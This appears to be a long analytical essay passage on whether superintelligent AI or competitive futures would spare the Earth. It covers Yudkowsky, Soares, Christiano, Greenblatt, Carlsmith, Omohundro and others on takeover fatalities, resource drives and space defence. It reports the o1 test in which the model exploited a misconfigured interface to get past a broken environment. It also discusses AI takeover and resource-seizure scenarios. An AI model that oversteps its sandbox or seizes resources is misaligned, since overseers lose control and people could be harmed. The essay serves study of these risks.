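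He did not claim that either scenario will happen, and he saw no strong reason to assume that competition does or doesn't favour them. He also acknowledged that an oppressive singleton could be permanent. A good singleton would not necessarily spare the Earth. It could tax the destruction of wild land as easily as it taxed outsourcing, but its rulers would do so only if they cared about wild land as well as conscious minds.

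### Futures that nobody chose

Bostrom worries about losing things of value. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, starts from a more neutral idea. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future could turn out to be pleasant. The definition excludes compromises that satisfy nobody completely and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

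Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers do, so they can support more people and usually win fights over land. If farming feeds ten times as many people, and each farmer fights only half as well, the farmers are still five times as strong. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

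Competition can shape the future permanently in two ways. If technology stops improving, whichever practices are most competitive then could dominate for good. Competition can also change what people value, so that by the time someone can stop it, they no longer want what earlier people wanted. An advanced civilization could then freely choose to take the Earth apart, because the minds that would have objected would have lost out long before.

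Modern life may make this seem less likely than it is. Wealth lets people in rich countries keep habits that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to remove them. Assadi argues that both conditions could end if growth reaches its limits.

Any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go.
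- Independent groups could agree to limit themselves and make the agreement stick.
- Defence dominance, which Hanson assumed for settled stars, could let people ignore their rivals.

Assadi's example of such an agreement comes from Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, then moved along by one each day, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which was practical because anyone who cheated would be fishing in somebody else's spot.

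Agreements between great powers are harder to check. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass an object as a warhead even if it held very little nuclear material. AI might make commitments easier to verify, but Assadi sees no reason to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

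If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 percent, the chance that agreements then fail at 60 percent, and the chance that defence also fails at 70 percent. Multiplying these gives about 29 percent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be under about 22 percent for the product to fall below 1 percent. Assadi offers no estimate and aims only to show that ruling out such a future takes a lot of confidence.

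The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition must win if all three conditions fail. Selection takes time, and a small disadvantage may not matter for centuries. Meeting one of the conditions would not guarantee a good result either. A world government could break up after a million years, or it could be a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals.

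### Societies that refused

Some societies did without a useful technology and survived. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean went on hunting and gathering long after farming had spread across the mainland. Assadi suggests that the sea protected them, because farmers long lacked the ships to reach them. But the British founded a penal settlement on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the Great Andamanese. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering, partly because the Indian government forbids outsiders to land.

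Japan had more of a choice. After its civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa government tightly controlled guns, although it never abolished them. It had no strong rival at home, and the sea kept foreign armies away. In 1853 American warships arrived, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army.

The Amish in North America are pacifists and refuse to own cars, yet their numbers keep growing. They don't have to defend their farms, because the police and soldiers of the United States and Canada do it for them, using technology that the Amish reject. An unspoiled Earth among advanced minds might survive in much the same way, but only while its protectors were strong and still wanted to protect it.

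A society can also refuse a technology more easily when refusing costs little. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If electricity takes 2 percent of a country's spending and the restrictions make it a quarter more expensive, the country loses half a percent of its income, which is not enough for a rival to overtake it. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, industry could develop substitutes. None of these cases shows that a society can refuse something as powerful as farming once its rivals have it and can reach its land.

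### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of forced adoption to present-day institutions and argue that people could lose control of the world without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today, partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people educated and fairly content.

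AI could remove that dependence. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that moves faster by letting AI make decisions. If a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, it has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could press the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing the government and public opinion. Competitors eventually displace anyone who resists these pressures.

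Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, or they might become unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first can turn into the second. If people's incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the price of land by 5 percent, land will cost about 4.3 times as much relative to income after 50 years. Parks and farms would be under the same pressure as homes, even if no AI were hostile to the Earth.

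In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it, such as people fighting back. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites smashed textile machinery in England, and in the 1830s farm workers broke threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

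This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly or look the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that people would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most power to resist before AI can replace them. Differences between regions could help or hurt. A cautious region might show that people can stay in charge and still live well, or it might fall behind and come under the control of a less cautious one. The outcome depends largely on how big the less cautious region's advantage is and whether the cautious region can defend itself.

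### Cultures that drift

In essays since 2023, Hanson has argued that whole cultures can lose out in this way. In the past, he says, the world had many small cultures, and those with harmful habits often died out. Today's few huge, rich cultures rarely fail, so their values can drift far from what would sustain them. His main example is falling birth rates. He expects small, inward-looking groups with many children to eventually replace cultures that don't correct themselves.

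The idea already appeared in his work on uploads. Hanson and Bostrom both mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged nine children. If all the children stay and have families of the same size, the group grows 4.5-fold each generation. With a new generation every 25 years, it grows a thousandfold in about 115 years. But high birth rates can fall, as the Hutterites' have, and children can leave. With five children per family, half of whom leave, the same growth takes about 775 years.

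A culture can also grow by recruiting other people's children. Bostrom cites research in which university-educated women had 35 percent lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling. Yet the number of graduates has kept rising, because universities take students from every kind of family. A culture that valued restraint and wild places could last in the same way if enough outsiders kept joining it.

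Hanson's 1994 answer was that selection can also act on how easily people pick up outside values. Groups that shield their children from other cultures lose fewer of them to those cultures. Uploads would be even harder to recruit, because copies have no childhood in which other cultures could influence them.

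## The price of leaving Earth its sunlight

Machines with no competitors could still ruin the Earth if they wanted all the energy they could get. Optimists often answer that the machines would not need to. Tipler believes they will leave, and even if they stay and surround the Sun with collectors, the Earth catches so little light that they could spare it and lose almost no energy. Critics dispute how small the loss would be, and whether a small loss would protect anyone.

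### Seventy-seven dollars

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is about 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share of the sunlight is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere, π*R*²/4π*d*², or (*R*/2*d*)². That comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, one part in 2.2 billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answered people who thought the size of the solar system made superintelligence safe, whatever it wanted. He compared the share of sunlight that reaches Earth with the same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which is about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77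 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of things he could buy.

The analogy is weaker as a forecast. Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who guessed that he would spare a two-billionth of his fortune for others would have been right. He would need more than $600 billion to give $77 to everybody, whereas the machine would have only one Earth to spare. People would also be asking the machine to leave them something they already have, which is a smaller request than asking for a present. Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds, because the machine needs some reason to spare the Earth in particular, but that reason might not have to be strong.

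### A window or a permanent gap

Yudkowsky's figure applies to a Dyson swarm with a gap exactly the size of the Earth that moves with the planet. Orbiting collectors could create this gap by turning edge-on whenever they passed between the Earth and the Sun.

A simpler design leaves a gap along the Earth's whole path. It suits collectors that the pressure of sunlight holds in fixed positions, since anything orbiting the Sun has to cross the plane of the Earth's orbit twice per orbit. The gap is a strip 2π*d* long and 2*R* wide, which is *R*/*d* of the sphere's area, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That share of Arnault's fortune is $7.2 million. The gap lets through 94,000 times as much light as the moving window.

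Both figures treat the Sun as a point and put the collectors near the Earth's distance. In fact the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. The rays that reach the planet come from its whole face, and at Mercury's distance they still form a beam about 860,000 kilometres across. Collectors there would need a much larger opening:

| Arrangement | Share of sunlight let through | Same share of $170 billion |
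|---|---|---|
| Moving window, near the Earth's distance | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Permanent gap, near the Earth's distance | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Moving window, at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanent gap, at Mercury's distance | 0.7 percent | $1.3 billion |

Most of the light in the last three rows would miss the Earth. The builders could catch it with more collectors farther out and bring the loss back towards $77, but they would have to build those extra collectors for the Earth's sake.

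The builders would also have to aim the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. If the swarm lay inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. Without a window to let sunlight through, this might keep the planet from freezing, but plants can't grow on infrared. If there were a window, the Earth would receive both and warm by roughly 50°C, far past the limit that Lovelock set for life.

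### Why a machine would want the last billionth

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even AI systems with harmless goals may do harm by taking whatever resources they can, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money for chess books and tutors. Getting both becomes a subgoal, which may lead it to break into computers and rob banks. It will also try to get these resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first.

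These goals are instrumental, so they last only as long as more resources help. A robot designed just to win one game has little use for a star, but one designed to be as certain as possible of winning can always use more resources to check its moves again. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to speed up the search. Omohundro did not think such behaviour was inevitable, but he concluded that designers would have to take great care to prevent it.

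Developers could try to build machines that are content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects this to fail for commercial reasons. If a company built an AI that only wanted to live in the woods with a solar panel, he argues, the company would call the project a failure and build another. Companies want machines that solve hard problems, and training machines to do so rewards persistence.

His evidence is a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. The episode is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that a machine will keep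 seeking more after the task is done.

Yudkowsky also argues that laziness is unstable. A lazy machine might find that the easiest way to get something done is to build an energetic one. And if training leaves a machine with a hundred different wants, a single insatiable one is enough to give it a use for the whole Sun.

### What people could offer in exchange

People might hope to trade for their sunlight. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and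 45 hours.

The law of comparative advantage compares trading with working alone, and assumes that both countries keep their land and their people stay alive. Suppose that a machine can get $77 of value from using the Earth's sunlight directly, and that everything people make with that light is worth $1 to the machine. It would then gain $76 more by seizing the light than by trading. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay, and Yudkowsky points out that many ended up in glue factories.

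This example leaves out the damage people could do in response if a machine took their sunlight. The light is worth only $77 to a machine worth $170 billion, so if people could do more than $77 of damage, the machine would do better to leave them their light. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be able to kill everybody before they could respond, in which case they could not deter it. People could do more harm to a weaker machine, but they would face the same problem as B in Fearon's model, because a promise the machine made while weak would be hard to enforce once it was strong.

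### Fuel, enemies and a quick start

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that a machine truly indifferent to life would destroy it. In his view, the machine could both mine asteroids and burn forests, and a forest would be worth burning if it held more energy than the machine used to collect it.

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. People use that much energy in roughly 30 years, so the biosphere would be a valuable source of fuel for a machine that was just starting out on Earth. The Sun gives off the same amount every 50 microseconds, so a machine with a swarm of solar collectors would gain almost nothing by burning the biosphere.

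Soares's next reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious threat to the first. He thought it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. But watching them would not take much energy either. Using 1,000 watts per person, ten times what a human body runs on, to guard eight billion people would take about one part in 48 trillion of the Sun's output.

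A machine would probably lose more from delay than from either. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only those now within about 16 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so each year of delay loses the machine about three parts in 16 billion, or one part in five billion, of everything it could ever have. That amounts to at least one galaxy a year, on most estimates of how many are within reach.

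In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how fast such an expansion could start. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and make it into solar collectors, whose power speeds up the digging. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* quotes their figure for the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity, 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 80 minutes, but at first the machines can collect hardly any of it. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed each load of rock would take about five years to become working collectors. On their figures, the machines would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury, with most of it removed in the last four.

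People on Earth would therefore see almost no dimming for 27 years. If the swarm's coverage tripled each year towards the end, sunlight would be down by about 1 percent after 27 years, 4 percent after 28, 11 percent after 29, a third after 30 and 100 percent after 31. Astronomers would notice the first 1 percent, which is ten times the Sun's usual variation over its eleven-year cycle, but by then the swarm would need only four more years to block the rest.

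The schedule may be far too fast. IFLScience also gives a slower, 174-year version, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticizes the paper's treatment of the planet. Heat is an obvious difficulty, because Mercury could radiate only about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts with its surface at 1,000 K. If the machines produced a joule of waste heat for every joule they spent lifting rock, and could shed it only from the surface, they would need about 13,000 years. With a hundredth as much waste heat, they would need about 130 years. Large radiators in space would shorten both times. Under any of these schedules, most of the dimming comes near the end, as long as the swarm powers its own growth.

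The Earth could become uninhabitable before then. Human energy use is now about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. If industry on the Earth's surface doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat would match that sunlight in about 13 years and warm the planet by roughly 50°C. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares about much else, thinks the by-products of rapid industry are more likely to cause mass death than a swarm is. A machine could avoid this by moving its industry into space sooner, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the machine by about a month rather than a year.

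### How much kindness it would take

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, which he considers unacceptable. But he thinks Soares overlooks the most important question. He estimates that a machine would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. That gain is so small that even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh it.

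Humanity's yearly income is around $100 trillion, so a trillionth of it is $100. People spend much more than that protecting wild places, and they also go to some trouble to respect gods they don't believe in and to treat fictional characters well. Christiano sees no reason to be confident that machines would lack every preference of this kind. Like Yudkowsky, he assumes that training leaves machines with an untidy mix of wants. If a machine has a hundred wants, one may be impossible to satisfy, but another may favour the creatures that made it. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind.

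Yudkowsky replies that human kindness grew out of accidents of history that machines do not share. People's ancestors had to trade favours, used empathy to understand one another, and were not clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom. Christiano answers that having many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds will probably have some causes of their own. He accepts that kindness would disappear if training went on long enough in situations where it was a serious handicap. Both men are reasoning mostly from a single example of an advanced mind, which is too little to support Yudkowsky's near certainty that machines would not care.

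Whether a mind with "slight concern" for the Earth would spare it also depends on how the mind weighs its aims. One kind of mind divides its resources among its aims, as a government divides a budget, and can always set aside a billionth for the Earth. Another kind chooses whichever outcome has the highest total value. If it valued the Earth as much as a million stars, and sparing the Earth meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion, it would refuse, even though it cares about the Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the first kind is quite natural, because even people who try to do the most good would not usually kill a planet's inhabitants to gain one more galaxy. His critics think this description fits people better than it fits machines trained to get the highest score.

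Even a mind that could spare a billionth of its resources may want something other than the Earth as it is. Soares gives the example of people who decide to preserve nature. They might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, and could end up with something that only resembled the original. A machine that liked people slightly might similarly prefer an improved version of them. Christiano replied that anyone who wants to help others will normally notice when they object, and try something else. Soares shifted slightly towards Christiano's view, and took more seriously the possibility that machines would keep people but change them.

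Christiano's reply works much better for people than for wild nature, because a forest can't object. A machine that consulted everybody who could answer might still replace the forest with a tidier one. A machine that can inherit a trillionth of human sympathy can also inherit a trillionth of human cruelty, and Christiano says explicitly that he leaves this possibility out of his argument.

### Payment from elsewhere

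Somebody else might offer the machine something in exchange for sparing humanity. If the machine expects to meet aliens one day, it could keep people, or records of their brains, in case the aliens want them.

In a stranger proposal, humans in other worlds who built AI that shares their values could devote some of their resources to whatever an unfriendly machine wants, provided that machines of its kind spare the humans in their own worlds. The two sides never communicate, so each has to predict what the other will do. Suppose that one world in a hundred goes well, and that sparing people takes a billionth of a machine's resources. The successful world would then need about a ten-millionth of its own resources to make up the loss to 99 machines. The successful humans could also run simulations in which a machine believes it has won, and reward it for sparing people. A machine that could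 not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give these ideas little weight. The successful humans would have many other uses for their wealth, and if success is very rare, they could not offer enough. The machine would also have to take this sort of reasoning seriously. Soares thinks friendly aliens might buy records of human minds, but he regards that as relying on strangers' charity after people have already died. The idea offers even less for the Earth, since a buyer who wants people does not need their planet.

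The planet might be worth keeping for what a machine could learn from it. A swarm would make other sources of knowledge easy to use. By a rough count of all the neurons animals have ever had, simulating 500 million years of their evolution would take about 10⁴⁸ operations, which a swarm performing 10⁴² a second could finish in about twelve days. But each run would produce different animals, and the machine could check its simulations only against real life. If waiting a year means losing one part in five billion, even modest curiosity could be reason enough to spare the Earth for centuries. That reason would disappear once the machine had recorded everything it wanted to know, as Schmidhuber expects.

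### People in shelters

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers train AIs instead of designing them, so the AIs' aims will be only loosely related to the ones the engineers intended. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who invented birth control. In their view, a superintelligence would pursue its odd aims as efficiently as it could, and a world without living humans would best satisfy most such aims.

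Greenblatt disputed the certainty of that conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published during the debate over the book. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, through their own preferences or through bargains. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent, mostly from industrial expansion, and less from the takeover itself and from machines that actively want people dead. On average he expects about half of all people to die. He says these figures are guesses, and a commenter on the notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

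In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he thinks people would fight back before industry killed them as a side effect. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average.

These estimates are all about people, who could survive without the rest of the living world. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the Sun's whole output were Arnault's fortune, 800 gigawatts would be about a thirtieth of a cent. Producing food would take more energy than the food contains, but even at 1 percent efficiency, the machine could feed everyone on a two-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight, so it could close the window in its swarm and keep people alive under lamps.

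Greenblatt writes that a machine with a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. He ranks the options by the resources they would take. Preserving the Earth would take the most, keeping people alive in their bodies would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of what the machine has. The less the machine cares, the fewer resources it is likely to use, and wild nature would be lost first.

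He still expects that preserving the whole Earth would take less than a billionth. A machine could give that up because it valued forests and whales, but it might also do so for people's sake. Most people would not choose to live in a shelter, and many care about wild places they will never visit. If the machine gave even slight weight to what people want, as well as to whether they are alive, it could preserve the living planet for them.

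## Carlsmith's question: can minds with good values hold their own?

A mind with no rivals could give up a billionth of its resources for the Earth and hardly notice. If it has rivals that give up nothing, they can reinvest the same share of their own resources, and its small sacrifice could grow into a large disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco. By goodness he meant things like consciousness, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Competition rewards power, and he worried that minds willing to sacrifice these things for power would tend to win.

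Carlsmith is sure that human workers can't keep up with advanced machines, but he thinks human values might. His example is a security guard who protects somebody's children while they sleep. The guard acts for parents who love their children, and the children don't have to do anything. A planet could be in the children's position. Forests can't compete with anybody, but the machines guarding them could be as fast and shrewd as any rival's, provided that they did what people who care about the planet wanted. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that they would, and asks whether those people would still be at a disadvantage.

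### Races that everyone regrets

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems. One is competition that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race or the race for the stars that Hanson described in "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Suppose two groups could divide 100 galaxies equally, but racing uses up 40 percent of whatever they take. Each ends up with the equivalent of 30 galaxies instead of 50, so both would gain by agreeing to slow down. They may not trust each other, but they want the same agreement, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep.

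Even a machine that cares only about making paperclips, a standard example of a powerful mind with a worthless aim, would want this agreement, because burning galaxies as fuel would leave it less material for paperclips.

Minds that want growth for its own sake pose the harder problem. Carlsmith calls them locusts, though he told his audience that he regretted the word. They enjoy burning a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so an agreement to slow down offers them nothing, and he compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard.

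Carlsmith may be too quick to rule out every bargain. A rival that wants territory would still lose ships and stars in a war, so by Fearon's reasoning it might prefer a fixed border. Only a rival that also enjoyed war would refuse, and Carlsmith does suppose that his locusts love weapons. But a border would not slow the race for stars that nobody owns yet.

### Copying the winner

Minds with good values might not need an agreement if they could do whatever their rivals do. In 2019 Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unfriendly AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means power and resources the group can use for whatever it later decides to do.

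The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then use the same method as if she were the second player. The players can't both win, so no such method exists.

Christiano's assumption implies that a group with a third of the resources can expect to end up with about a third of the influence, whatever its values, so good values don't guarantee victory. Caring minds would behave exactly like the paperclip machine until the contest was over, then use the resources they had gained for something better.

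Copying a rival completely could also mean copying what it does to the Earth. If the fastest way into space is to strip-mine the planet, minds that copy this strategy to keep their share of influence will lose what they wanted to protect. The owners of a forest can't turn it into ships and still have it, so it is not a flexible resource.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith described several ways the assumption could be false. His main example is a locust, a rival that gains speed by burning what others want to keep. If using up a galaxy made the next trip 1 percent faster, a locust would do it, while minds that wanted living worlds in that galaxy would not. He doesn't know whether such gains are possible, since that depends on the physics of space travel.

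Moral limits on conduct could also be a handicap. A rival might lie, break treaties or hide its factories among the people on Earth, and guardians who refused to harm those people would find the factories hard to attack. The most effective strategy might require tyranny or widespread suffering. Free societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks that period tested far too few of the possible political systems to settle the question. Keeping promises can also help a group find allies, if enough potential allies value honesty.

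Minds that care about something fragile can be coerced by rivals who threaten it. Carlsmith was thinking of biological humans, who need protection that machines don't, and a living planet needs even more. A rival could threaten to ruin the Earth's air unless the planet's guardians gave up territory elsewhere. The threat would have no effect on minds that didn't care about the Earth.

Some rivals may not mind if their successors want something different, and would then save the effort of checking every copy and colony. If guardians skip those checks, their successors may no longer remember after a thousand generations why the guardians kept the forests.

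Rivals that don't stop to think also have an advantage. A civilization with no rivals could spend a century reflecting before it launched its first probes and lose only about one part in fifty million of everything it could reach. But if a neighbour launched at once, with probes that travelled at the same speed, the civilization that waited could lose every unclaimed star.

One member of the audience objected that these arguments could go either way, because minds with bad values can also have scruples or fragile things they want to protect. Carlsmith agreed that he was cheating a little, since he could pick the most dangerous rival from all possible minds and nothing guarantees that such a rival will exist. He also doubts that minds can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, because the winner can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

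But he thinks competition pushes minds towards the dangerous type, even if nobody sets out to create a locust. A mind that values growth as a means to something else may do slightly better if it starts to value growth for its own sake, and over many generations selection could make growth the final goal.

### What a fixed share costs

Suppose a caring group and a rival start out equal in size inside the solar system. The rival reinvests everything it produces. The caring group spends a tenth of its output on protecting the Earth, so it grows at nine-tenths of the rival's rate. By the time the rival has doubled ten times, the caring group has doubled nine times and is half the rival's size. If the caring group spends a share *s* of its output this way, then after the rival has doubled *n* times, it is 2ˢⁿ times as large as the caring group.

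The growth rate determines how quickly the gap widens. If the rival grows by 2 percent a year, the caring group falls to half the rival's size after about 350 years. If the rival doubles every year, that takes only ten years.

The number of possible doublings limits how wide the gap can get. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, which leaves room for roughly 44 doublings. The last column of the table shows the defensive advantage that the smaller, caring group would need to hold on to a planet if its rival put all its output into an attack. An advantage of 10 means that attackers must use ten units to overcome each unit of defence.

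| Share of output spent on protection | Caring group's size after 44 doublings, relative to the rival | Defence advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 210 |
| 3.3% | 37% | 83 |
| 1% | 74% | 136 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1,030 |
| Nothing until the end, then 10% | 100% | 10 |

Spending more on guards from the start can leave the planet less safe. A group that spends a tenth on guards ends up with a weaker guard than one that spends a hundredth, because its economy ends up so much smaller. Among groups that spend a constant share, the strongest final guard comes from spending about 3.3 percent. Growing first and spending on guards later works far better, as long as the planet survives until then.

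Few rivals would use all their resources to attack. One that only wanted resources would not use up more of them taking the Earth than it expected to gain, so a fairly small guard might deter it.

Assuming a constant share is also too pessimistic if the planet only needs to be left alone. Sparing the Earth is a large sacrifice while most industry is still on the ground, but it takes only about one part in two billion of the sunlight once a swarm surrounds the Sun. If it delayed the caring group by one doubling early on and by almost nothing later, the rival would stay about twice as large. The caring group would finish with a third of the solar system, which is plenty for looking after one planet. Guards use resources continuously because they have to keep up with the rival's weapons, and so do checks for changing values. If the checks take 2 percent of output throughout, the rival ends up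 1.8 times as large.

### Is it easier to defend than to attack in space?

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. He concluded that attackers would need to use far more matter and energy than defenders, assuming no new physics changes this. He added that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about the details. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast has retold the argument weapon by weapon.

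Lasers arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If collectors around many stars fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Tearing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about two milliseconds. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is a thousand times too short. But the attackers would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so a habitat that kept changing course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

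A projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light can carry sensors and correct its aim, but defenders who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare, and they would only need to deflect it. A sideways push of one millimetre a second, 1,000 years before impact, would move it 32,000 kilometres off course, more than twice the width of the Earth. The projectile could steer back, but it would have to carry its fuel across intergalactic space, while the defenders would be using lasers at home.

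Invasion fleets look like the worst option. They have to slow down, which makes their exhaust visible for thousands of years, and then they face an industrialised galaxy with their own supplies millions of light years away. Wiblin concludes that even a paperclip machine would get more paperclips by staying home than by invading its neighbours.

The defenders in this war survive by spreading out. They take the hydrogen out of their stars and divide it among billions of habitats that never stay on a predictable path. Wiblin quotes Millidge's remark that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". But the Earth needs the Sun intact and follows an orbit that anyone can calculate far in advance. Wiblin lists the Earth among the fixed targets that lasers would devastate. A civilization could therefore be almost impossible to wipe out and still be unable to protect the one planet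 it cared about.

An attacker that wanted the Earth's materials would gain nothing by vaporizing them from another galaxy, so this weapon would mainly be useful to enemies that want to destroy or blackmail. The defenders could keep hidden weapons and threaten to strike back, which might deter a blackmailer. But Millidge makes an exception for attackers driven by hatred or ideology, who may fight even when they expect to lose more than they gain.

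Millidge's other exception is a young civilization that has not yet prepared its defences. The first advanced minds in the solar system would be young, and their most likely enemies would be close by. An attacker firing a laser from 150 million kilometres away, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, sees its target as it was 8 minutes earlier, and the beam takes another 8 minutes to arrive. A habitat accelerating at a hundredth of the Earth's gravity can move only about 50 kilometres in those 16 minutes, so attackers could sweep the whole area where it might be. Relying on movement for safety has a drawback even for mature civilizations, because Wiblin's scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than an orderly Dyson swarm.

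There may also be weapons that no defence can stop. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could set it off, owning most of the galaxy would not protect anybody. Setting it off would not capture any resources, but a group might still threaten to do it.

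The greater the defence dominance, the more resources defenders can safely leave unused. According to *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, defenders must be able to withstand any weapon that others could build from those resources. Suppose attackers seize everything the defenders have left alone, and both sides put all they have into the war. If each unit of resources spent on defence can withstand three spent on attack, the defenders need at least a quarter of the total to hold out. If it can withstand 99, they need only 1 percent and could leave the rest wild. The post applies the same reasoning to science. Minds content to stop inventing would still need defences against whatever others might invent.

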